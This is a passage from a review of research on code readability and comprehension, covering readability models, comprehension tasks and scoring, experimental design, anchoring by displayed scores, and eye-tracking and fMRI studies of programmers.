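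He also added features that treat code as something people see on a screen:

- **Regularity.** The number of spaces at the start of each line forms a series, like a sound signal. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, shows whether the series changes smoothly or erratically. Dorn did the same for line length and other properties.
- **Colour.** Most code editors give comments, names and keywords different colours. Dorn measured how much of the text each colour covers and how regular the coloured blocks are.
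- **Alignment.** He counted runs of lines in which the same kind of symbol, such as `=`, starts in the same column.
- **Language.** He measured how many identifiers contain English words.

Dorn's model correlated with the average ratings at a rho of 0.72, compared with 0.51 for the average rater and 0.31 for Buse and Weimer's published tool. For example, two-thirds of raters gave a 4 or 5 to a Python sample with several short functions of the same shape, but the tool scored it 0%. The tool gave 94% to a seven-line CUDA sample that two-thirds of raters had given a 1 or 2. Comments made up 61% of the CUDA sample's characters, but most of that was old code disabled by turning it into comments.

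A fairer test is to retrain Buse and Weimer's features on the new ratings. When Dorn did this, his model's advantage in F1 shrank to 5% over all the samples, though it was 16% to 26% within single languages. The published tool's failure therefore seems to come more from its training on short Java snippets rated by students than from its choice of features.

The best predictors varied with the language and the rater, and a single score for everyone hides these differences. Line length was the strongest feature for Java and for all the samples together, but it did not contribute to the Python model, where the strongest was identifiers per line. Whitespace mattered to people with at least five years in industry but not to those with a mainly academic background.

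### Words in names and comments

None of these models pays much attention to what the words in the code mean. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, added features for that purpose. One measures how far the comments and the identifiers share a vocabulary:

consistency = words in both / words in either

Textual coherence is a similar measure of the overlap in words between blocks of code, such as the two branches of an `if`, on the theory that a method about one thing will keep using the same words. Another feature groups lines by shared words and counts the groups to estimate how many concepts the code deals with. Others measure whether the words are in a dictionary, how specific they are and how many meanings they have.

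The strongest of the textual features was the readability of the comments, measured with the Flesch formula for ordinary prose:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / phrases) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Suppose a programmer puts the comment "skip crashed runs" above the `continue` in `count_high`. The comment has three words and one phrase. The model counts each group of vowels as a syllable, so it counts four here, and the comment scores 91. "Keep crashed runs" also scores 91, even though it describes the opposite of what the code does.

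For this study, the researchers also collected new ratings. They chose 200 complete Java methods of 10 to 50 lines that differed as much as possible, and invited 30 students to rate them all, of whom nine finished. The researchers report high agreement, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, against 0.96 for Buse and Weimer's raters. Cronbach's alpha estimates how reliable an average is, and it rises with the number of raters. With 120 raters, an average correlation of 0.3 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.98, but nine raters would need about 0.84, far more agreement than Shape of Code found between students. The raters may have agreed more easily because the methods varied so much.

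Scalabrino and colleagues then retrained every set of features on each set of ratings. The percentages are the shares of snippets that each model put in the right class:

| Features | Buse and Weimer's 100 snippets | Dorn's 360 samples | The 200 new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer's | 81.0% | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| Posnett's | 78.0% | 72.8% | 66.0% |
| Dorn's | 81.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Textual only | 74.0% | 78.1% | 76.5% |
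| All but the textual | 83.0% | 80.6% | 77.0% |
| All | 87.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |

Adding the textual features to all the others raised accuracy by 4.0, 3.3 and 7.0 percentage points, but these gains are uncertain. The 4-point gain on Buse and Weimer's data amounts to four snippets. None of the three gains was statistically significant alone, although the combined result was, with a small effect. In *Improving Code Readability Models with Textual Features*, Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the model on the same 100 snippets, and it reached only 79.0%. Measured by AUC rather than accuracy, Posnett's three features did best on those snippets, with 0.880 against 0.867 for the full model.

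The tests may also have been somewhat too easy. For the feature that counts concepts, the researchers picked the setting that best predicted the ratings in all three datasets, so the test snippets influenced the model. They also divided the snippets at random, so a model could be trained and tested on code from the same project. On a new codebase, the model's accuracy would probably be lower than 84%, which already means that about one verdict in six is wrong.

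### Neural networks and professional raters

A neural network can learn features from the text of the code without researchers choosing them in advance. But it would still be learning to predict particular people's ratings, and the three datasets contain only 660 rated pieces of code, which is very few for training a large network. In *Using Deep Learning to Automatically Improve Code Readability*, Vitale, Piantadosi and colleagues try to automate the fixing of unreadable code with neural networks, because a model that flags hundreds of unreadable passages leaves developers to fix them by hand.

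More ratings from students would not show what professionals find readable. In Ribeiro and Travassos's study, less experienced participants found Python snippets more readable when they had more lines, while more experienced participants preferred fewer. Yet both groups felt they understood the longer versions better. A model trained on the less experienced group's readability ratings would presumably score longer versions higher, and one trained on the other group's would score them lower.

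General programming experience may not be enough either. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) argue that what makes code easier to understand in practice also depends on a project's culture and guidelines, which controlled experiments leave out. Dorn's raters included many professionals, but they rated snippets cut at random from projects that most of them had presumably never worked on. An overseer usually reads code within a project that has its own conventions, and can open the other files.

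### Changes that developers call improvements

Most readability work in practice consists of small changes to existing code, such as renaming a variable or splitting a long function, and the developer wants to know whether the new version is better. *Improving Source Code Readability* (Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, 2019) found that readability models failed to capture changes that developers had labelled as readability improvements.

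This is unsurprising given how researchers train the models. A classifier learns to separate unrelated snippets, which differ in many ways at once, whereas two versions of the same function often have nearly the same value for every feature. The score can also move in the wrong direction. If `count_high` had started out with the names `a`, `b` and `c`, a developer who renamed them `count`, `row` and `limit` would have good reason to call this an improvement, yet Posnett's score would fall from 0.74 to 0.69.

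Fakhoury and colleagues found that other tools did detect characteristics specific to these changes. These tools calculate additional metrics, check for style problems, or detect refactorings, which change the structure of code but not its behaviour. Some of the same researchers later presented *A Model to Detect Readability Improvements in Incremental Changes* at ICPC, a conference on program comprehension. A model for changes would help an overseer who has asked for a clearer version of a program check whether the new version is clearer, provided that the developers who labelled the changes read code roughly as the overseer does.

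## Testing whether readers understand a program

Instead of predicting ratings, researchers can set readers a task and see how well they do. Two reviews count the tasks that researchers have used. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, cover 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to understand particular lines of code. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, cover 54 studies that compared different ways of writing the same code, and leave out studies of comments. Many studies set several tasks, so they appear in more than one row:

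| What readers do | Wyrich and colleagues (95 studies) | Oliveira and colleagues (54 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Give an opinion | 27 | 30 |
| Predict the output | 26 | counted under questions |
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | 27, including output |
| Explain or summarise the code | 22 | 18 |
| Recall the code | 7 | 7 |
| Find or fix an error, or judge whether the code is correct | 11 | 10 |
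| Fill in missing parts | 3 | no separate count |
| Change or extend the program | 5 | 8 |

Nine of the 54 studies in Oliveira and colleagues' review relied on readers' opinions alone. Opinions are more common there than in Wyrich and colleagues' review, probably because Wyrich and colleagues included only studies that set out to measure understanding.

### What each task shows

Asking readers to rate `count_high` takes seconds, but the ratings don't reliably show who understands it. A reader who overlooked `row.ok` may rate the function as highly as one who noticed it.

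A tester can ask readers to predict the function's output, and a computer can mark their answers. Suppose the limit is 5 and the list contains a missing row, then rows scoring 7 and 5 with `ok` true, then a row scoring 9 with `ok` false. The function returns 1. A reader who thinks `>` includes the limit would answer 2, and so would one who overlooks `row.ok`. A reader who thinks `continue` ends the loop would answer 0. But if the list held only the row scoring 7, all of these readers would answer 1 and seem to have understood. The result therefore depends heavily on the input the tester picks. A reader can also trace every step correctly without working out what the function is for.

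Questions can cover a program's purpose as well as its behaviour, but some require very little understanding. In one study that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed, readers had to say whether all the variables in a program were global, meaning accessible from anywhere in it, which they could presumably tell from the declarations. A question about purpose is usually more informative, although someone who knows the subject may be able to answer it without reading the code.

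Asking readers to explain the code in their own words makes guessing harder. But someone has to judge the explanations, which is why Oliveira and colleagues don't consider this method objective. A reader could give a fair summary of `count_high`, such as "It counts the high scores that are OK", from the names alone without noticing that the function skips missing rows.

Other researchers have tested memory, assuming that code that is easy to understand is also easy to remember. In an experiment by Love, people had three minutes to memorise a program and four minutes to write it out again. Scoring such a test by exact text would penalise someone who understood the program but rebuilt it with different names.

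A cloze test also relies partly on memory. Readers study the code, the tester removes some lines, and the readers fill them in. If the tester removed `continue` from `count_high`, a Python programmer might put it back out of habit, since `continue` often follows a check for `None`. If the tester removed the condition on `row.ok`, the reader would have to remember it, because nothing else in the function implies it.

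Testers can also ask readers to look for errors, which is closer to what an overseer does. The tester can introduce a mutation, a small deliberate error such as changing `>` to `<`. Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues in which professional developers looked for a defect in short pieces of C# code. The developers found the defect faster when the names in the code were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters.

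To find an error, though, readers need to know what the code is supposed to do. The `<` in `count_high` is wrong only if the function should count high scores. Readers may also find the error after understanding only that line, or understand the function but miss the error because they read too quickly.

The most realistic task is to change the program, for example by making `count_high` also report how many rows were missing. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, point out that it is hard to tell which part of such a task depends on comprehension. Someone who takes 30 minutes may have understood the function in one minute and spent the other 29 struggling to write the new code.

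The tasks require different skills, so doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Yet 20 of the 54 studies in Oliveira and colleagues' review tested only one skill. The skill tested most often, in 25 studies, was tracing what a program does step by step.

A larger gap is that none of the 95 studies tested whether people who understand code better go on to do anything else better. They tested how naming or experience affects comprehension, or how comprehension correlates with other measurements. So an overseer can't tell from them whether high scorers would later catch more errors or make better decisions about the code.

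### Scoring answers and time

Wyrich and colleagues found that researchers measure correctness in different ways. Some count right answers, while others count recalled statements, failed attempts before a right answer, or the number and severity of mistakes. Some researchers time the reading, others time each question, and others time the whole task. None of the studies in Oliveira and colleagues' review used time as their only measure, which makes sense because a fast answer can be wrong.

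Scalabrino and colleagues recorded perceived understanding, correctness and time separately and then combined them. They gave 63 students and professional developers up to eight Java methods each from a set of 50. Readers could open related code and search the web, as they would at work. They then clicked a button to say whether they had understood the method or couldn't.

If readers said they understood the method, it disappeared and they answered three questions. One was about the meaning of an identifier, such as "CMS". Another was about what a call to one of the project's own methods did, and the last was about why the code used a certain external component. Readers who said they couldn't understand the method got no questions.

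The researchers defined six proxies. The table gives their values for three imaginary readers of the same method, where the longest time anyone took was 400 seconds:

| Proxy | What it records | Two answers right, 100 seconds | Three answers right, 400 seconds | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Binary Understandability (PBU) | Whether the reader claims to have understood | yes | yes | no |
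| Time Needed for Perceived Understandability (TNPU) | Seconds before the reader makes that claim | 100 | 400 | no value |
| Actual Understandability (AU) | Share of questions answered correctly | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual Binary Understandability (ABU50%) | Whether AU is above 50% | yes | yes | no |
| Timed Actual Understandability (TAU) | AU, reduced according to the time taken | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary Deceptiveness (BD50%) | Whether the reader claims to have understood but AU is not above 50% | no | no | no |

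The formula for the timed score is:

TAU = AU × (1 − time / longest time)

The reader with two right answers scores 2/3 × (1 − 100/400) = 0.50. The slowest reader scores 0 even with every answer right, the same as someone who gave up. This seems hard to defend if the score is supposed to measure understanding.

The score also depends on who else takes part. If the slowest reader had taken 200 seconds instead of 400, the reader who took 100 would have scored 0.33 for the same answers in the same time. TAU can therefore help compare readers within one experiment, but it would be a poor pass mark for an overseer.

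One very slow reader can distort the scores in the other direction. The longest time in the experiment was 1,649 seconds, while three-quarters of the times were no more than 164. With that maximum, a reader who took 164 seconds would lose only a tenth of their score, so time would hardly matter for most people. Scalabrino and colleagues therefore replaced extreme times with the highest time that wasn't extreme. This fixes the distortion, but every reader whose time they reduced ties for slowest and scores 0.

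Faster readers do not always understand a program better. Chin and Holmes note that in Scalabrino and colleagues' research, professional developers took longer than students but performed better. An overseer who reads carefully would lose points under TAU for taking longer.

The other proxies also have gaps. None of the three questions required readers to predict what the method would do with a particular input, so a reader could answer all three correctly and still not know what happens when a value is missing. Scalabrino and colleagues rightly call three correct answers necessary for full understanding and do not claim they are sufficient. TNPU is also undefined for readers who gave up, so the average time for a very hard method comes only from people who thought they had understood it.

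Binary Deceptiveness is probably the most useful of the six measures for an overseer, because it identifies readers who are confident but wrong. About a fifth of the experiment's 444 evaluations fit this description.

### Choosing the readers and the code

Just over half of the studies in Wyrich and colleagues' review tested only students, and nine tested only professionals. Students are easier to recruit, and those who have taken the same courses are fairly similar, which makes differences between versions of the code easier to see. But several studies that Chin and Holmes cite found that students and professionals understand code differently, so an experiment on second-year students may reveal little about senior engineers.

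The number of readers ranged from 5 to 277, with a median of 34, which is a small number. Suppose a researcher splits 34 people into two equal groups, and 12 of 17 answer correctly with one version and 9 of 17 with the other. Even if the versions were equally hard, a gap at least that large (18 percentage points) would occur by chance in more than a third of such experiments. Chin and Holmes recommend calculating beforehand how many people an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size.

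Researchers can learn more from a small number of readers by using a within-subject design. This design tests every reader under every condition, such as code with full names and code with abbreviated names, and compares each person's results across conditions. A between-subject design tests each reader under only one condition. The within-subject design suits code comprehension well because readers differ so much, and 69 of the 94 experiments in Wyrich and colleagues' review used it.

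The weakness of a within-subject design is that people learn as they go. Someone who has worked out `count_high` with its original names already knows what it does when they see it again with single-letter names. The researcher can use a different function for each condition, but readers may still improve with practice or get tired. The usual remedy is to randomise the order of the conditions or counterbalance it, so that half the readers start with one condition and half with the other. About a third of the within-subject experiments did neither.

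A between-subject experiment avoids this problem, but one group may contain better programmers. Researchers can first test people's skill or ask about their experience, and then form balanced groups. Only 6 of the 25 between-subject experiments did so. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but small groups can easily still differ a lot in skill.

In 38 studies the researchers wrote at least some of the code themselves, while 22 used open-source code and only three used closed-source code from industry. Writing code for the experiment lets researchers control its length, layout and names. Samples of existing code differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to know which difference caused a result.

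But controlling an experiment can remove difficulties that matter at work. Fifteen studies obscured names or removed comments and other clues to force people to read line by line. Ten avoided code that required special knowledge of a subject, and four avoided rare libraries or heavy use of libraries. Those four would probably have excluded the cookie snippet, which is hard only for readers who don't know the library.

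Most of the code in these studies was short, and researchers often admitted that their results might not apply to longer programs. One experiment used snippets of 3 to 24 lines, and another aimed for 50 to 100. Readers usually saw the code without the rest of the project and were given no reason to change it.

### Changing one part of a program

To find out whether a feature makes code harder to understand, a researcher can write several versions that do the same job and differ, ideally, only in that feature. Feitelson describes three experiments of this kind. In the experiment with 220 professional developers, the main snippets all checked whether a number was in one of several ranges, and the developers had to work out what each snippet would print. Every developer saw 11 to 14 of the 40 snippets in random order. Four of the versions compare like this:

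| Version | Average time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nested `if` statements | 16.7 seconds | 17.5% |
| One combined condition | 23.5 seconds | 8.2% |
| Loop over an array | 35.0 seconds | 45.0% |
| Loop with arithmetic on the counter | 46.6 seconds | 32.5% |

Developers were fastest with nested `if` statements but made the fewest mistakes with the combined condition. They were also faster with the array than with the arithmetic, but made more mistakes with it. Ranking the versions by time therefore gives a different order from ranking them by errors.

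Developers took longer and made more errors on the versions with loops, but loops may not account for all of the difficulty. One of these versions also required developers to look up values in a two-dimensional array, and the other required them to do arithmetic.

The same experiment also compared seven `for` loops that had the same cyclomatic complexity and differed only in their starting value, end condition and direction. Developers took about as long to answer when the end condition was `i <= n-1` instead of the equivalent `i < n`, but they made about 20% more errors. Counting down instead of up added about 4 seconds to the answer time and raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points.

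Feitelson's experiment on repetition used an image filter that replaces each pixel with the median of the 3-by-3 square around it. Pixels at the edge of the image don't have all eight neighbours. One version checks for each neighbour in turn, in eight similar blocks of code. The other first copies the image into a larger one with a border of zeros, so that no neighbours are missing.

The repetitive version has 49 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 18, compared with 33 lines and 13 for the other. Yet the 20 students who took part found repetitive code easier, judging by both their times and their ratings. They presumably worked out the first block and then recognised the rest. An eye tracker recorded about 40% less time on each successive block. Feitelson suggests that a complexity metric could reduce the weight of each repetition by the same amount:

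complexity of k repetitions = C × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6ᵏ⁻¹)

C is the complexity of one block. Eight repetitions would count as about 2.5 blocks instead of 8. This is a reasonable first estimate, but it comes from a small experiment. The two versions of the filter also handle the edges differently, so repetition may not be the only reason one was easier.

Names are easier to isolate, because a researcher can replace them without changing anything else. Feitelson's naming experiment used six functions from popular Java packages. Some developers saw the functions with letters in place of names. If they hadn't worked out a function after ten minutes, the researchers revealed some of the names.

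The original names saved time on three of the functions and made little difference on the other three. All four misunderstandings came from developers who had seen the original names. In one function with two strings, for example, the programmer had named one string's length `length` and the other's `size`, which are easy to mix up.

### Conflicting results on comments

Experiments on comments have reached conflicting results, though comments should also be easy to test, since a researcher can delete them and the program will still run. Chin and Holmes describe an experiment by Börstler, with 104 students, in which comments improved readability but not comprehension. Sampaio replicated it with 106 students and found that comments improved comprehension but not readability.

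Nielebock then partially replicated the original experiment with 277 students and developers. Participants thought the comments were helpful, but the comments did not affect readability ratings or comprehension. The readability findings are less certain than the comprehension findings, because Chin and Holmes report the readability results of Börstler's and Nielebock's experiments differently in their summary table and their text.

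Börstler and Sampaio both used cloze tests on constructed Java code of 22 to 54 lines, so neither the task nor the length explains why they disagree about comprehension. Their readers may have differed, or one of the results may be due to chance. Comments could also help readers do well on a cloze test without much understanding, since a comment that describes a missing line may give away the answer.

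Nielebock's experiment compared comments with good names. Deleting a comment removes information, and the researchers wanted both versions of the code to contain the same amount, so they gave one version comments and deliberately obscure names, and the other good names and no comments. The experiment therefore didn't test whether comments help when the names are already good, which is what most programmers want to know. Chin and Holmes also point out that neither version resembles the code developers write.

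A similar problem arose in an experiment by Tempero and colleagues on splitting code into smaller methods. One version had well-named helper methods, and the other kept the code together, with comments describing what each helper would have done. The researchers didn't find that splitting the code helped, perhaps because the comments and the method names gave readers the same information.

Chin and Holmes tried to avoid these problems by analysing existing code instead of testing readers. They studied about 604,000 methods from 49 large projects in five programming languages, and argued that someone must have understood this code because developers had written, changed and reviewed it. They found that methods with comments were typically longer and more complex than methods without, which fits Buse and Weimer's guess that programmers tend to comment code that is already hard to read.

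The analysis uses a large sample of real code, but it can't detect whether a reviewer approved a method without understanding it. The assumption that somebody understood the code is also weaker if an AI system wrote it and a busy person reviewed it.

### Showing readers a score before they judge

Even a carefully chosen task can give a misleading result if something else on the screen influences the reader. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) tested whether a complexity score could have this effect through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen.

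In the study, master's students in software engineering, who had nearly six years of Java experience on average, read three Java methods. For each method, they worked out what it would return for five inputs and what its documentation said it should return. They knew that the code might contain bugs, so they couldn't rely on the documentation. Afterwards they rated how hard each method was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

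The researchers put a made-up "understandability" value, on the same scale, next to the code. One group saw a 4 beside every method and the other saw an 8. Both groups read the same three methods, each with a Cognitive Complexity of 19. To make the metric look reliable, the instructor had first shown everyone an easy example with a value of 1 and a much harder one with a value of 9.

The researchers analysed the results of 43 students. Ratings for the three methods added up to an average of 15.40 out of 30 in the group that saw a 4, and 20.83 in the group that saw an 8. This large effect amounts to 1.8 points per method, a little under half of the 4-point difference between the displayed values. Because every group saw a score, the experiment can't show whether the 4 lowered the ratings, the 8 raised them, or both.

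Both groups of students had an average TAU of 0.37, calculated in this experiment from the number of correct answers out of 30 and the total time. But 43 students are too few to rule out that the displayed score moderately improved or worsened performance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.62 to 0.61 standard deviations).

Wyrich and colleagues argue that students are suitable subjects for studying a basic mental process like anchoring, and cite evidence that experienced people are susceptible to it too. If so, an overseer who sees a tool's readability score and then agrees with it has not provided an independent check. It would be better to ask for the overseer's rating before showing the score.

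## Tracking eyes and brain activity while people read code

A comprehension test records a reader's answers, but not which lines they looked at or how hard they thought. Eye trackers and brain recordings can capture some of this as the person reads. Researchers use them to find out which parts of a program are difficult and why, and some hope to detect misunderstandings without writing test questions.

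### How an eye tracker records reading

A typical eye tracker shines infrared light at the reader's eyes, films the reflections and estimates where on the screen the person is looking. Software then groups readings that are close together in space and time into fixations, which are periods of a few hundred milliseconds when the eye stays in one place. *Eye Movements in Code Reading* (Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues, 2015) used a tracker that takes 120 readings a second, so a fixation of 250 milliseconds would contain about 30 readings. The quick jump to the next fixation is called a saccade. People take in visual information only during fixations.

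A saccade back to earlier text is called a regression. For example, a reader of `count_high` might reach `count += 1` and look back at `count = 0`. In ordinary prose, about 10% to 15% of fixations are regressive. Difficult text usually leads to longer fixations, shorter saccades and more regressions.

These signs are harder to interpret in code, because a program often doesn't run in the order it is written. Someone tracing the loop in `count_high` has to return to the `for` line for every row, so their regressions could mean they are following the program correctly.

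### Signs of mental effort

Pupils widen slightly when people think hard. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) measures this by subtracting a baseline diameter from each later reading and averaging the differences. It treats an average increase of more than 0.1 millimetres as a sign of high effort. The baseline comes from the first 60 milliseconds of the session, which is shorter than a typical fixation. Pupils also respond to light, so a bright patch of screen at that moment could distort the baseline and every difference calculated from it.

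Electroencephalography, or EEG, uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. Researchers split the signal into frequency bands, including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) and alpha (about 8 to 13). Theta waves tend to strengthen with mental effort and alpha waves tend to weaken, so some studies measure effort by the ratio of theta to alpha. EEG tracks changes within a fraction of a second but shows only roughly where in the brain they happen.

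Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity much more precisely. An active brain region needs more oxygen, and blood that carries oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that doesn't. But the change in the blood only peaks after about 5 seconds and takes about 12 seconds to fade once the task ends, as Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues explain in *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2014). A reader may look at dozens of words in that time.

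To detect mental effort with fMRI, researchers look for more activity in the brain regions used for the task and less activity in the default mode network, a set of regions linked to mind-wandering.

Some researchers record eye movements alongside EEG or fMRI because neither shows which line a person is reading. *CogAdapt* (2026) lists studies that combined eye tracking with fMRI, EEG or near-infrared recordings, which use light to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. In one of the near-infrared studies, Fakhoury and colleagues found that unsuitable names increased readers' mental load.

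### The steps of a study

Before recording, researchers calibrate the eye tracker by asking the reader to look at points at known positions. Busjahn and colleagues did this before every task, but the recorded positions were still often too high or too low, which can happen when people move their heads. An error of one line is enough to move a fixation from `continue` to the test for `None` above it, so Busjahn and colleagues worked in pairs to correct every recording by hand. *Empirical Analysis of Eye Movements during Code Reading* (Busjahn, 2021) later presented a new way to correct these errors.

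Next, researchers divide the screen into regions, such as lines or words, and software tries to assign each fixation to one of them. Some fixations land on empty space and can't be assigned. Busjahn and colleagues matched 91% of fixations on English text to a line, but only 83% of novices' fixations on code and 73% of professionals'. More than a quarter of the professionals' fixations are therefore missing from any result that depends on lines.

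Brain studies also need a baseline task. Working out what a program prints also involves seeing text, moving the eyes and pressing a button, all of which produce brain activity. Researchers choose a second task that involves everything except comprehension, and subtract its brain activity from that of the comprehension task. In Siegmund and colleagues' experiment, people looked for syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon, in the same programs. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021), Peitek, Apel and colleagues asked people to click whenever they spotted an opening bracket.

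The subtraction works only if people don't understand the code during the baseline task. Siegmund and colleagues checked this in a pilot study by asking participants whether they had understood the programs in order to find the errors. The participants said they had done so only occasionally.

Researchers discard unusable recordings and average the rest, since the signal from one person doing one task is too noisy to interpret on its own. Peitek and colleagues discarded one of their 19 brain scans because of head movements. They also removed 3 of 304 code tasks because the reader had pressed a button within three seconds. The analysis compares thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, so researchers apply a correction that limits false positives.

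### How novices and professionals move through code

Busjahn and colleagues wanted to know whether people read programs from top to bottom, as they read prose. They recorded the eye movements of 14 novices taking a Java course in Berlin and six professional software engineers. After reading each program, participants wrote a summary, gave the final value of a variable or answered a multiple-choice question.

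| | Novices, English text | Novices, first Java programs | Novices, all programs | Professionals, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements that don't go backwards | about 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Words looked at | 83% | 60% | 52% | 41% |
| Average saccade (degrees of visual angle) | 2.28 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 3.12 |

The professionals made longer jumps, went back more often and looked at fewer words. In prose, long jumps suggest easy text and going back often suggests hard text, so the usual signs of difficulty conflict here. Busjahn and colleagues think the professionals were using their knowledge of how programs run.

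To check this, the researchers compared each reader's path with the written order of the lines and with the order in which the computer executes them. They illustrate the method with a four-line program that counts down from 3. Its written order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and its execution order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2. An algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA sequences aligns the reader's path with each order. It adds 3 points for a match and subtracts 3 for a mismatch and 1 or 2 for a gap.

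In this example, one reader's path scores −12 against the written order and 2 against the execution order. But people often go through a program more than once. If the algorithm can repeat each order, both scores rise to 24, so the eye movements fit four readings from top to bottom as well as two in execution order.

The professionals' gaze paths fitted execution order better than written order, while neither order clearly fitted the novices' gaze paths better. However, the two groups had only two programs in common. The other programs the professionals read were more complex, and the execution order of those programs differed much more from the written order. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the code. The experiment also had only 21 recordings of professionals, and its comparison between reading English and reading Java seems to rest on six novices.

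*What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* describes a later replication with 12 novices and 19 intermediate programmers. The study was designed partly to measure how the order of the code affects reading. Its findings on experience agreed with those of Busjahn and colleagues but not with another replication by Peachock and colleagues.

Eye tracking could also help explain why experiments on comments conflict. If adding comments doesn't change test scores, fixations can show whether readers ignored the comments or read them and learned nothing new. *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study that effect. In an earlier eye-tracking study cited by Busjahn and colleagues, Fan found that comments helped programmers group larger blocks of code into chunks, but didn't help them identify beacons.

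### The first brain scans of people reading code

Siegmund and colleagues ran the first fMRI study of program comprehension. They tested 23 short algorithms, like those first-year students learn, on 41 students to find programs that took between 30 and 120 seconds to understand. The brain signal fades before the task ends if a program is too easy, and the reader may give up if it is too hard. They kept 12 programs, the longest with 18 lines.

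Seventeen students then read the programs in the scanner. One program, for example, reversed the word "Hello", and the reader had to work out that it would print "olleH". The researchers had replaced helpful names with uninformative ones so that people would have to build the meaning from individual statements. Each of the 12 rounds consisted of 60 seconds of comprehension, 30 seconds of rest, 30 seconds of looking for syntax errors and 30 more seconds of rest. Readers pressed a button when they had an answer and typed it in after leaving the scanner.

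Five regions, all in the left half of the brain, were more active during comprehension than during the search for errors. Earlier research had linked these regions to working memory, attention and language. Siegmund and colleagues suggest that readers combine words and symbols into larger and larger chunks, as in Shneiderman and Mayer's bottom-up account, and silently repeat the values of variables to keep them in mind.

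But each of the five regions takes part in many kinds of thinking, so activity in one doesn't prove that a particular kind took place. For example, one region is often active when people speak, which nobody did in the scanner. The researchers had to decide which processes were relevant, and others might decide differently. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) disputes, in its title, that understanding code relies mainly on language regions. Peitek and colleagues cite two studies that compared reading code with language and memory tasks and found activity in regions used for formal logic and general problem-solving.

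Siegmund and colleagues also included people who had tried to understand the programs but hadn't given a correct output or description. This makes sense in a study of the process of comprehension, but it means the pattern of activity reflects attempts to understand code, whether or not they succeeded.

### Comparing brain activity with complexity metrics

Peitek and colleagues used the same approach to test whether complexity metrics reflect mental effort. They chose 16 Java snippets from a pool of 50 so that the metrics would vary. The 19 participants, all students, had up to 60 seconds to work out what each snippet would print. Between snippets, they did a short attention test to stop them thinking about the code, then rested. After the scan, they sorted the snippets into piles by complexity.

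The researchers focused on four metrics: the number of lines, a Halstead measure, McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and DepDegree. DepDegree counts data dependencies, which link each use of a value to the earlier statements that could have set it. In `count_high`, the value in `return count` could come from `count = 0` or `count += 1`, so that line has two dependencies.

The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and signal strength in five brain regions. Negative values for the default mode network mean that it became less active as the metric rose, a sign of greater effort.

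| Brain region | Lines | Halstead | Cyclomatic | DepDegree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle frontal gyrus (attention, working memory) | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Middle temporal gyrus (meaning of words) | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Angular gyrus (combining information) | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Default mode network, rear | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Default mode network, front | −0.39 | −0.42 | 0.04 | −0.29 |

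Halstead's measure tracked effort most consistently, followed by DepDegree. The number of lines tracked it to some extent, but cyclomatic complexity did not. Correlations were mostly small for a sixth region, Broca's area, which helps process sentence structure.

Two of the snippets, both 17 lines long, show how cyclomatic complexity can mislead. One checks for a hurricane and has a cyclomatic complexity of 7, while the other averages an array and has a complexity of 3. Everyone solved the hurricane snippet, in 21.5 seconds on average. Only 47% solved the other, and it took them 49 seconds. Cyclomatic complexity counts every branch, but participants could skip some of the `if` statements in the hurricane snippet once they had found the answer.

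Peitek and colleagues also tested 37 other metrics. Cognitive Complexity did better than cyclomatic complexity, but its correlations with brain activity were small at best. Some cruder counts, such as the number of branching statements and the maximum depth of loops, also had stronger correlations than cyclomatic complexity. No single metric predicted effort accurately across the brain, so the researchers suggest checking several simple metrics instead of searching for one that covers everything.

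These results are uncertain because the correlations compare averages for only 16 snippets. With so few snippets, a tau of at least 0.36 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20. Comparing 41 metrics with four active regions gives 164 correlations, so about eight would reach that level even if no metric were related to brain activity. The metrics are also hard to separate. For example, longer snippets tended to have more data dependencies (tau = 0.59).

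The snippets also covered a narrow range of complexity. None had a cyclomatic complexity above 8, which is below the limit of 10 that many teams use. The metric might correlate with effort in more complicated functions, but those wouldn't fit on a screen in the scanner.

An earlier fMRI study by some of the same researchers gave partly different results. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that in the earlier study, the number of lines had the weakest correlation with concentration, and higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with lower concentration. Halstead's measures and DepDegree correlated with concentration in both studies, so the evidence for them is somewhat stronger.

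### Estimating comprehension from the signals

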